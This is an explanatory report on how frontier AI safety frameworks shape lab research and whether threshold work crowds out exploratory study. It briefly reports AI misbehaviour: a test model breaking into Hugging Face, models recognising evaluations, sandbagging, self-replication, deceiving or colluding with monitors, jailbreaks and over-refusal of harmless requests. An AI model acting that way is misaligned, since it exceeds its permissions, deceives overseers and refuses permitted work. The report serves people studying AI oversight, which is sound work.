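# How safety frameworks shape research inside frontier AI laboratories

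## What safety frameworks are, and the kinds of research done in AI laboratories

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities its models might acquire, how it will test for them, and what precautions it will take once they appear. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, followed within eight months. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

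Safety frameworks cover catastrophic harms from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Such harms include a model giving help with a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Companies cover more ordinary harms in other policies. The same companies employ researchers who study the safety of AI models, and many of the commitments in a framework depend on their work, since someone has to build the tests and check whether the filters work. This report is about how far those commitments determine what the researchers study, and whether more open-ended work receives less support as a result.

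### How a framework works

The basic device of a safety framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, specified safeguards will be in place. Anthropic (2026) explained in a February retrospective on its policy that it chose the conditional form because the risks did not exist yet when it wrote the policy and could arrive quickly. A conditional promise lets a developer commit early but take on most of the burden only when the condition comes true.

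A hypothetical developer wants to release Heron, a large language model, to the public. Its team starts with a threat model, a specific account of how Heron could lead to serious harm, including who acts, what steps they take and what happens as a result. The team imagines a person with a science degree, a small budget and no expert colleagues who wants to make a biological weapon. They trace the steps from intention to mass casualties and identify where such a person would currently get stuck. Heron would increase the risk if it helped the person past any of those points.

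The developer uses this story to set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it must take stronger precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives a threshold by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to complete one. For Heron, the threshold might be "can give a person without specialist training enough help to produce a weapon they could not otherwise produce". Measuring whether a model has reached this threshold is harder than the wording suggests.

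Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something the threat model depends on. Heron's developer begins with quick tests, such as multiple-choice questions on laboratory procedure. If Heron does far worse than human experts, its developer can put off further testing for a while. A good score is much less conclusive. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Heron's developer may therefore run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

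METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers somewhat behind the leaders, gives a fair idea of how developers test for dangerous capabilities, though METR labels many of its details as placeholders. To test how much a model helps non-experts with harmful tasks, METR suggests giving them harmless tasks that require similar skills. A finding that a model cannot do something counts only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. They would have to retrain the model to attempt harmful tasks, connect it to useful tools and search for the best prompts, because a malicious person with a full copy of the model might do the same. The developer would repeat the tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. Google DeepMind adds an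 alert threshold a little below the critical one, meant to flag a model that may reach the critical threshold before its next full assessment.

If Heron crosses it, the developer needs safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Some safeguards restrict how people use the model. A second model screens questions and answers, the developer trains Heron to refuse harmful requests, and staff vet customers who want fewer restrictions. Other safeguards protect the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because anyone who steals the file can run Heron without any filter.

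The developer then decides whether to proceed. Under METR's template, it halts further frontier development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting the evaluation, that its security matches the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, and whether other publicly available models already offer similar help with few protections, and it acknowledges that such assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The last step is reporting. METR's template requires a capability report within two weeks of internal approval and commercial release. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering capabilities, threat models, safeguards and the overall level of risk.

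Every step that follows an evaluation depends on its result. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

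### The three main frameworks, and the laws that now require them

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version listed in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) is 3.2, effective 29 April 2026. A later revision may now be in force, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic had not announced with either of its spring revisions. Anthropic calls its tiers of protection AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which is aimed mainly at chemical and biological misuse by people of modest means. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that the policy keeps the ASL-3 protections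 but no longer sets out a series of higher ASLs.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, which first appeared as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. It follows three "Tracked Categories" of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and its levels are High and Critical. In *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, because with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Version 2 appears to be still in force in December 2026, but it may soon be replaced. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI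 training* announced work on a further framework, for structured safety arguments that a developer would write before continuing a training run.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and the 2026 version added a lower class, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels and two tracked ones. They range from help with weapons to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

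Safety frameworks began as voluntary policy, and legislation now covers part of them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will require the same when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains those duties in detail.

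Developers have tended to respond to the law with a separate document. Anthropic has a *Frontier Compliance Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian act and the European code. Announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The original frameworks therefore still contain much that the companies chose themselves. From about 2025 on, an increase in a laboratory's evaluation work could be due to the company's own policy or to the law.

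### What safety researchers do

Heron's story has so far involved people who test capabilities and people who build safeguards, but laboratories also employ safety researchers for other work. Alignment training shapes what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Researchers train the model on examples, ratings and written principles so that it stays honest and keeps within its instructions. Anthropic calls its written principles for Claude a constitution. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns of activity inside the model produce an answer, much as a neuroscientist might study a brain if they could record its activity without limit.

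Researchers also study model behaviour by putting a model in many situations and describing what it does. They might test whether it flatters people or abandons a right answer under pressure. Before a release, laboratories do a more formal version of this, called an alignment assessment, which looks at tendencies such as deception.

Research in any of these fields can be threshold-driven, meaning that a laboratory chose it because it needed the result for its safety framework, either to judge whether a model has reached a threshold or to meet a safeguard requirement. Anthropic's classifiers, which are models that screen what users send and what Claude returns, are a clear example. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard.

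Exploratory research looks for and describes model behaviour without testing a fixed hypothesis or checking whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose a researcher reading Heron's conversations notices that the model agrees more readily with users who mention that they are doctors. She has no theory about why, and no decision about releasing Heron depends on what she finds. She changes the profession, then the subject, language and length of the conversation, and records when the effect grows and when it disappears.

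A study can be both threshold-driven and exploratory. Suppose she next wonders, out of curiosity, whether Heron can tell a test from real use. If it can, every evaluation it has passed becomes a little less reliable, and her result bears directly on whether the model is safe to release. In practice, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August risk assessment that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, may be more prevalent than the company believes. Google DeepMind has made "stealth and situational awareness" one of its tracked levels. Anyone who sorts papers into the two categories has to decide where such studies belong, and the choice can change the totals.

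Philosophers and historians of science drew similar distinctions long before language models existed. Friedrich Steinle, in *Entering New Fields* (1997), used early research on electricity and magnetism, including Ampère's experiments of 1820, to describe exploratory experimentation. In this kind of work, experimenters vary one condition after another, look for stable regularities, and often have to invent the concepts needed to describe them. Steinle found it typical of periods when a field has no settled theory to test, which seems a fair description of the study of language models. Donald Stokes, in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), argued against placing research on a single line from pure to applied. He instead classified it by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether a practical use inspires it. Bohr's physics meets only the first criterion, Edison's inventions meet only the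 second, and Pasteur's microbiology meets both.

Steinle distinguishes research by method and Stokes by motive, so neither distinction exactly matches the one between threshold-driven and exploratory research. But Stokes's distinction does show that exploratory safety research can have practical aims. The researcher who studies Heron's deference to doctors, for example, may care a great deal about patients. Threshold-driven research can also require exploration, even under a deadline, when nobody has a theory of what is being studied.

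### What crowding out would mean

Crowding out is a fall in one kind of research, compared with what would otherwise have happened, because resources went to another kind. These resources include people, computing power, access to models, and prestige. The model versions most worth studying are often unreleased or stripped of their safeguards, and a laboratory may reserve them for release testing. If promotions and executives' attention go to work that clears a model for launch, ambitious researchers will move towards that work even if nobody orders them to.

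The last part of the definition matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. Before it adopts a framework, Heron's developer has 40 safety researchers, 10 of them doing exploratory work. Two years later it has 70, still with 10 doing exploratory work. The exploratory share has dropped from 25 per cent to 14 per cent, but the number of exploratory researchers has not changed. Has the framework crowded anything out?

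The framework's effect on exploratory research depends on what the same developer would have done without it, which the observed figures can't show. The developer might have grown to 52 safety researchers and kept a quarter of them, or 13, on exploratory work. In that case the framework eliminated three exploratory posts. Or, with no public promises to keep, management might have cut safety research and left only six people on exploratory work. In that case the framework saved four posts, even though the share of safety researchers doing exploratory work fell by nearly half.

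Computing power raises the same difficulty. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost, and that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. That figure is unusually concrete for a safeguard, but it does not show how OpenAI would otherwise have used the capacity. It might have gone to exploratory safety research, but more training or serving more paying customers seem at least as likely.

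Outsiders can seldom observe how a laboratory would staff its research without a safety framework, and often they cannot observe how it staffs that research now. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If even the team's existence can be disputed, outsiders cannot find out how many of its members spend Fridays on unscheduled experiments. The frameworks also set no minimum level of staffing or investment to measure against. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to one for its safety goals, but it did not.

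Comparing similar laboratories with and without a framework is difficult because the three leading developers all adopted theirs between September 2023 and May 2024. There was hardly any period in which one of them had a framework while its closest rivals did not. A single laboratory can be compared before and after adoption, but over the same years models went from chat programs to agents that write and run code, and that alone would have changed what safety researchers wanted to study.

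On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, outside organisations whose staff will assess safety from inside the company. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. The list he quotes does not include budgets, staffing or projects that managers turned down. The assessors could still hear about such projects in conversation, but Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

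## Why tying research to thresholds might displace other work, or pay for it

Outside assessors would need some idea of what to look for even if they could publish everything they heard. Economic theory suggests two possible effects, which could both occur in the same laboratory in the same year. A framework could draw researchers away from exploratory work by making work tied to thresholds easier to see and reward. It could also bring in extra money for safety research, some of which might reach exploratory work.

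### When an employer can measure only part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Their opening example is a debate of the time over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that standardised tests measure. Such a bonus can improve the tested skills as intended and still do harm by drawing teachers away from the untested ones.

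In the main version of the model, how burdensome the worker finds his effort depends only on the total attention he gives to all his tasks. An extra hour on one task therefore makes an hour on any other more burdensome. If the employer raises the reward for one task, the worker shifts attention to it from the others.

In one case, a reward for one task draws all effort away from the others. A homeowner can measure whether her contractor finishes on time but not whether he is careful or gives helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing to her without some of that care. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into punctuality, so her best contract is a flat fee. The flat fee works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people enjoy working up to a point. The contractor will do that much work without a bonus, and since he doesn't mind how he divides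 it, he divides it as she asks.

Their formula for two tasks covers less extreme cases. If the employer can measure only the first task, the best rate of reward for it, α₁, is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more of each task. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes for the worker as he does more of the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes harder as he does more of it. The denominator lowers the reward when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ₁²).

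The numerator matters more for safety research. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should reward the measured task less than its value alone would justify. She may want to penalise it if the other task is valuable enough. But if doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a reward for the measured task encourages both.

Threshold-driven research is the measured task here. Heron's developer can see whether the team finished the biology evaluation before the release meeting, but it has a much harder time judging what it gained from a researcher who spent the spring working out why Heron defers to doctors. A promotion, a share of computing power or a hearing from executives is a looser reward than a contractor's bonus, but it could also lead researchers to favor the measured work.

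The theory also gives reason to doubt that displacement will happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers seldom use strong incentives because sensible employers foresee the distortion. They cite evidence from the electronics industry, where difficulty in measuring a salesperson's results was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff rather than use independent representatives. Laboratory leaders who value exploration could likewise keep the rewards for threshold work modest. Displacement would therefore happen only if leaders undervalued exploration or were not free to set the rewards. The second seems quite plausible, because once a company has publicly promised to run an evaluation before release, skipping it is at least embarrassing, whatever its leaders think of the evaluation's scientific value.

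### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Heron's safety team has 10 units of effort to divide between threshold work (m) and exploration (u). The value for safety is 4√m + 6√u. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times the effort on either kind of work gives twice the value from it.

The split is best when a little more effort would add the same value to threshold work as to exploration. That happens when 2/√m = 3/√u, so the team should put 3.1 units into threshold work and 6.9 into exploration, for a total value of 22.8.

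Now suppose the reviewers who decide budgets and promotions see all the value of threshold work but only a third of the value of exploration. The team maximises what the reviewers see, 4√m + 2√u, by putting 8 units into threshold work and 2 into exploration. The reviewers are satisfied and the team works as much as before, but the true value falls by 13 per cent to 19.8.

Suppose also that the framework persuades the company to raise the team's budget from 10 units to 16. The team still divides its effort four to one, so threshold work gets 12.8 units and exploration 3.2. The value is now 25.0. Exploration has fallen by more than half from its original 6.9, and yet the work as a whole is worth more than before. The framework pays for its own distortion, in terms of total value, once the budget passes about 13.3. (A team that divided 16 units well would have reached 28.8, so the distortion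 still has a price.)

Exploration itself is much harder to restore. With the reviewers' view unchanged, the budget would have to reach 34.6 units before exploration got back to 6.9. The outcome depends heavily on how much of exploration's value the reviewers can see:

| Share of exploration's value seen by reviewers | Split of 10 units (threshold work / exploration) | True value | Budget needed to restore a value of 22.8 | Budget needed to restore 6.9 units of exploration |
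|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1 / 6.9 | 22.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 5 / 5 | 22.4 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Half | 6.4 / 3.6 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 19.2 |
| One third | 8 / 2 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 34.6 |

If reviewers recognise two thirds of the value of exploratory work, the total value of the research falls by almost nothing, even though exploration loses more than a quarter of its effort. So a laboratory might gain more by helping its reviewers recognise good exploratory work than by arguing about the budget.

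The example favours exploration by giving it the larger weight. If the weights were reversed, with 6 for threshold work and 4 for exploration, reviewers who see a third of exploration's value would shrink exploration to about half a unit, but total value would fall by only 7 per cent. Someone who thinks exploration is a luxury can accept the whole argument about incentives without being very worried by it.

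The starting point is also generous, because it assumes that reviewers saw everything clearly before the framework, which is true of few companies. If reviewers were already judging safety researchers by how much they helped the product, exploration may already have been well below 6.9.

### Goodhart's law and the release date

The argument so far has assumed that a finished evaluation is worth what the reviewers think. Goodhart's law describes one way that assumption can fail. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

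*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act on, lists four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them fit safety research well. In "regressional" Goodhart, the measure and the goal are only imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. A laboratory that judged its safety work by the number of evaluations completed would have roughly this problem. "Extremal" Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the relationship changes, often without warning, when somebody pushes the measure beyond the range in which it used to track the goal. A high refusal rate might be a fair sign of a careful model until the developer trains hard to raise it and gets a model that refuses harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

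Goodhart's law has limits, however. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and especially on how common very large gaps are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, so that very large gaps are not so rare. It's hard to say which kind of gap safety evaluations have. A test that slightly overstates a model's skill at laboratory procedure has a small gap. A danger that no threshold covers would be a very large one, and exploratory research is one of the few ways to find such a danger.

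Thresholds can also put pressure on a laboratory to conclude that a model hasn't crossed them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has warned that unreasonable requirements encourage goodharting. A laboratory under this pressure might spend a disproportionate share of even a large budget for threshold work on studies that could justify saying a model is below the threshold.

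Release dates also draw teams away from exploratory research, and would do so even if everyone valued it correctly. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that an evaluation is worth 4 points if the team finishes it before this month's launch and nothing afterwards. An exploratory study is worth 6 points now and 5 per cent less next month. The team has time for only one of them. Its manager compares losing 4 points with losing 0.3 and postpones the study, which is sensible if next month is quiet. But if there is a launch every month, the manager makes the same choice each time and the study never happens, even though skipping one evaluation worth 4 points would have made time for a study worth 6.

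Laboratories would have product launches and deadlines without a safety framework, but a framework can tie safety researchers to those deadlines. Fixed reporting dates have a similar effect, and a laboratory that must publish regular Risk Reports always has another date approaching.

### How a framework could pay for basic science

Hiring offers some evidence that tying research to thresholds may pay for other work. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* listed four groups that had needed to "ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the policy's requirements: Security, Trust & Safety, the Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities) and Interpretability. The first three are predictable for a policy about dangerous capabilities. Interpretability is more surprising, because much of that research isn't aimed at a particular threshold.

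The claim is direct evidence that a framework can bring people into safety work, but weak evidence about how many. Anthropic gave no numbers, and at the time it was arguing for laws modelled on its own policy. More hiring in interpretability also doesn't show that the new people did exploratory work, since a laboratory could assign them to build monitoring tools.

A framework can also give safety teams authority. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 retrospective that it had meant the policy to act as an internal forcing function, a public goal that makes an organisation do something it might otherwise put off. By making safeguards a condition of launching and training models, the company hoped to show a large and growing staff that the safeguards mattered. Under such a requirement, a safety researcher who asks engineers to change a production system is not asking for a favour, because their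 own launch depends on her work. She may then find it easier to get model access or spare computing time for other projects, although this is an inference, and the opposite could happen if her colleagues think that safety has already had its share.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic found with biology. A company that needs to know then has a reason to fund better science, including basic research on what test results mean and how models behave when they suspect they are being tested.

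A company has more reason to pay for this research if the result could change what it does. If the safeguards are cheap, it can put them in place as a precaution and leave the question open. Anthropic did take precautions in its uncertain cases, though it also supported a long laboratory trial to get more evidence. If the safeguards are ruinously expensive, the company may prefer not to know whether they're needed. Demand for better science should be strongest between these extremes, when safeguards cost enough to be worth avoiding if they're unnecessary, but not so much that the company would rather not find out.

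An older version of this dispute concerned pure and applied research. Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime science and wrote an influential plan for funding research afterwards, believed that applied research would drive out pure research wherever the two mixed. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes compares this belief to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, and disputes Bush's claim with Pasteur as a counterexample. Bush's view implies that a laboratory would have to keep exploratory researchers well away from the release process, but if Stokes is right, the laboratory might lose some of its best research problems by doing so.

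The terms of research funding probably matter as much as the amount. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute tolerates early failure and gives its scientists freedom to experiment, while the government grants had shorter review cycles and deliverables set in advance. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of inquiry. The institute also selects its scientists carefully, and a matched comparison can only partly correct for that. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the funding argument, because research money tied to a threshold and a due date is more like the government grants, and doubling it may not produce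 much exploration.

### Where the model fails

Researchers also have their own motives. Suppose Heron's team enjoys exploration so much that the pleasure counts as much to them as another third of exploration's value. Even if reviewers saw only a third of that value, the team would split its effort five and five, as it would if reviewers saw two thirds. Many safety researchers could find work elsewhere, so a laboratory that wants to keep them may have to let them follow their curiosity. But some researchers enjoy designing evaluations most, and their tastes would push the split the other way.

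Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who can reward the main job accurately can allow more personal business at work, because the reward keeps enough of the worker's attention on the job. A salesperson on commission can make private phone calls that a bureaucrat on a fixed wage can't. By analogy, a laboratory with clear evaluation targets might give its researchers more freedom once they have met them. The analogy is loose, since private business in the model benefits only the worker, but it suggests that measurement can sometimes protect free time.

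The illustration also counts each unit of effort once, as either threshold work or exploration, but the study of whether Heron can recognise a test would be both. Under the multitask formula, a reward for one kind of work encourages the other only if doing the first makes the second easier for the researcher. It isn't enough that the two are more useful to the laboratory in combination. The reward could well have this effect when a team builds a system for running thousands of test conversations to meet a threshold, because the same system can then run an exploratory study with little extra work. It's less likely to with an uplift trial, because a researcher who spends months recruiting volunteers learns little about how to study flattery.

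Effort is also less interchangeable than it is in the model. An interpretability researcher cannot quickly take over a biology trial, so a new trial may cost the company money without taking anyone away from interpretability. Computing power moves between projects more easily, so competition would probably appear there first.

Finally, the illustration gives both jobs to one team. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards. For a laboratory, this would mean an exploratory group with its own budget and no launch duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. Separation would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because whoever divides resources between the groups would still see one group's results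 much better than the other's.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Exploratory research could fall as a share of safety work whether threshold requirements displace it or help pay for it. It is therefore more useful to compare the absolute amount of exploratory research and the total safety budget before and after a requirement changes.

Suppose Heron's developer adds a threshold that takes two units of work to assess. If the total stays at 10 and exploration falls by two, the new work has displaced the old. If the total rises to 12 and exploration stays the same, the framework has brought in enough resources to cover the new work. If the total rises to 13 and the extra unit goes to research that no threshold requires, the framework has expanded exploration too. A rise to 11 would mean that new resources covered one unit of the assessment and the other unit displaced exploration.

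Removing a requirement is probably the better test. If the requirement was displacing other work, the researchers assigned to it return to exploration and the total amount of research hardly changes. If it was justifying the budget, the total shrinks, and exploratory projects that depended on the same staff or equipment may shrink too. A company may take a year or more to reassign people, so a lack of change in the first few months would be weak evidence. A developer that drops a requirement because it has lost interest in safety will probably cut exploration at the same time, which could be mistaken for evidence that the requirement had justified the budget.

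It would also help to know how exploratory work changes around launches. If it dips before each release and recovers afterwards, the launches are only delaying it. But if the same projects stay on the list through several releases and then disappear, something has crowded them out.

The most direct evidence would be a laboratory's record of which projects it turned down and why. For example, if it denied an exploratory project computing power until a launch evaluation was finished, that would show that threshold work and exploration were competing for the same machines.

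## Which research the framework documents ask for

Laboratories seldom publish lists of the projects they turned down, but they do publish their safety frameworks, which can be read as lists of research tasks. Three frameworks appear to be in force in December 2026: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three call for a lot of research on what models can do, but they differ much more in how much research they call for on what models tend to do.

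### One row of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July. Version 3.3, in May, had revised the threshold for novel weapons, which explains the updated threshold in the August Risk Report. The main part of the policy is a table with four rows: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For each, Anthropic describes a threshold, sets out its own plans and recommends what every frontier developer should do. It doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it uses them to plan its work.

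The row on non-novel weapons covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them with catastrophic results.

Researchers have to test whether a model gives that much help, probably with an uplift trial. The threshold refers to people with basic backgrounds, so the testers have to recruit such people. It also includes deploying a weapon, so a test of laboratory skills covers only part of it. Anthropic puts no number on "significantly", so the researchers must decide how large a difference counts, preferably before they see the results. Anthropic doesn't name the tests either, and says it cannot yet give very specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

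Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers. To keep this promise, researchers need a measure of robustness that stays consistent from year to year. Scores are comparable if researchers reuse the old collection of attacks, but those attacks become outdated. Adding new ones keeps the test realistic, though a worse score may then mean only that attackers have improved.

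The same plan includes red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting them. Anthropic uses both, along with intelligence about real attackers, to continually assess the threat from jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Unlike an evaluation before a launch, this work has no end point, so in the earlier illustration of a team with ten units of effort, it would take up a fixed number of units before anyone chose between threshold work and exploration.

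Finally, Anthropic recommends that a developer write a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights. Part of that argument is that jailbreakers would find the safeguards difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Researchers therefore have to learn how often a jailbreak works and how long it lasts before staff block it. For illustration, suppose a person needs 200 forbidden answers and has a jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts. They would need about 10,000 attempts, compared with 200 if the jailbreak always worked, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice them.

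Other parts of the policy require more study of how Claude behaves when nobody is attacking it. To cover the risk from misaligned systems, which might pursue goals their developers didn't intend, Anthropic promises to describe its models' "capabilities and propensities" in its Risk Reports. It also recommends that developers gather evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Alongside the threshold for automated research, it plans "systematic alignment assessments" of Claude's patterns of behaviour. These would draw on interpretability and include adversarial tests of Anthropic's own auditing methods.

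These promises are broad enough to cover much exploratory research. If the researcher who studied Heron's deference to doctors worked at Anthropic, she could plausibly argue that a similar study of Claude belonged in a systematic assessment of its behaviour. But her manager could run the same standard deception tests on every model and consider the promise kept.

Anthropic also deliberately keeps the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. "Our RSP is only one part of our overall approach to safety," the company writes, and it points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts as ways of dealing with other concerns. A topic's absence from the policy is therefore poor evidence that nobody at Anthropic studies it.

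### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains more openly how it decides which risks deserve regular attention. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can construct or adopt evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
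- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

For each capability it tracks, OpenAI maintains a threat model, measures the capability in every deployment the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

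Insisting on measurement makes sense because a threshold nobody can measure can't trigger anything, and a company could claim indefinitely that its models were still below it. But the requirement also favours risks that already have a good test. They can qualify at once, and OpenAI then has a continuing reason to improve the test. OpenAI allows itself to construct a new evaluation for a risk that has none, so that risk can qualify later, but somebody must first fund the work while the framework gives the risk less priority. Over several years this could widen the gap between well-measured and poorly measured risks, even if they were equally dangerous at the start.

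The pace of launches probably strengthens the effect, because a risk that a computer can score fits a schedule of frequent releases much more easily than one that takes an expert three months to investigate. OpenAI writes that it needs methods that scale because it now releases better models more often. Every covered model goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, automated tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, follow when the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, wants more evidence.

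Research on everyday behaviour faces obstacles besides measurability. Heron's deference to doctors would be easy to measure, since a researcher could ask the same questions with and without the claim to be a doctor and compare the answers. But it would fail the severity criterion, because a few bad answers about dosage are unlikely to injure thousands of people. A gradual harm could be very large, for example if years of asking a chatbot for advice made people less able to judge for themselves, but OpenAI might still not track it if there were time to notice and correct it.

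### Risks that OpenAI lists for further research

OpenAI has a separate list of Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in a safety test from how the model would perform in real conditions;
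- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that monitor it;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

Some of these five capabilities need better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others may do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on for its tracked risks. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for all five, improve the science of measurement and publish summaries of its findings where feasible, but it doesn't promise to measure the capabilities in every covered deployment.

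Nuclear weapons are an example of a very severe risk that OpenAI has difficulty measuring. Much of the relevant expertise is classified, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. (It also mentions physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, so measurement isn't the whole explanation.)

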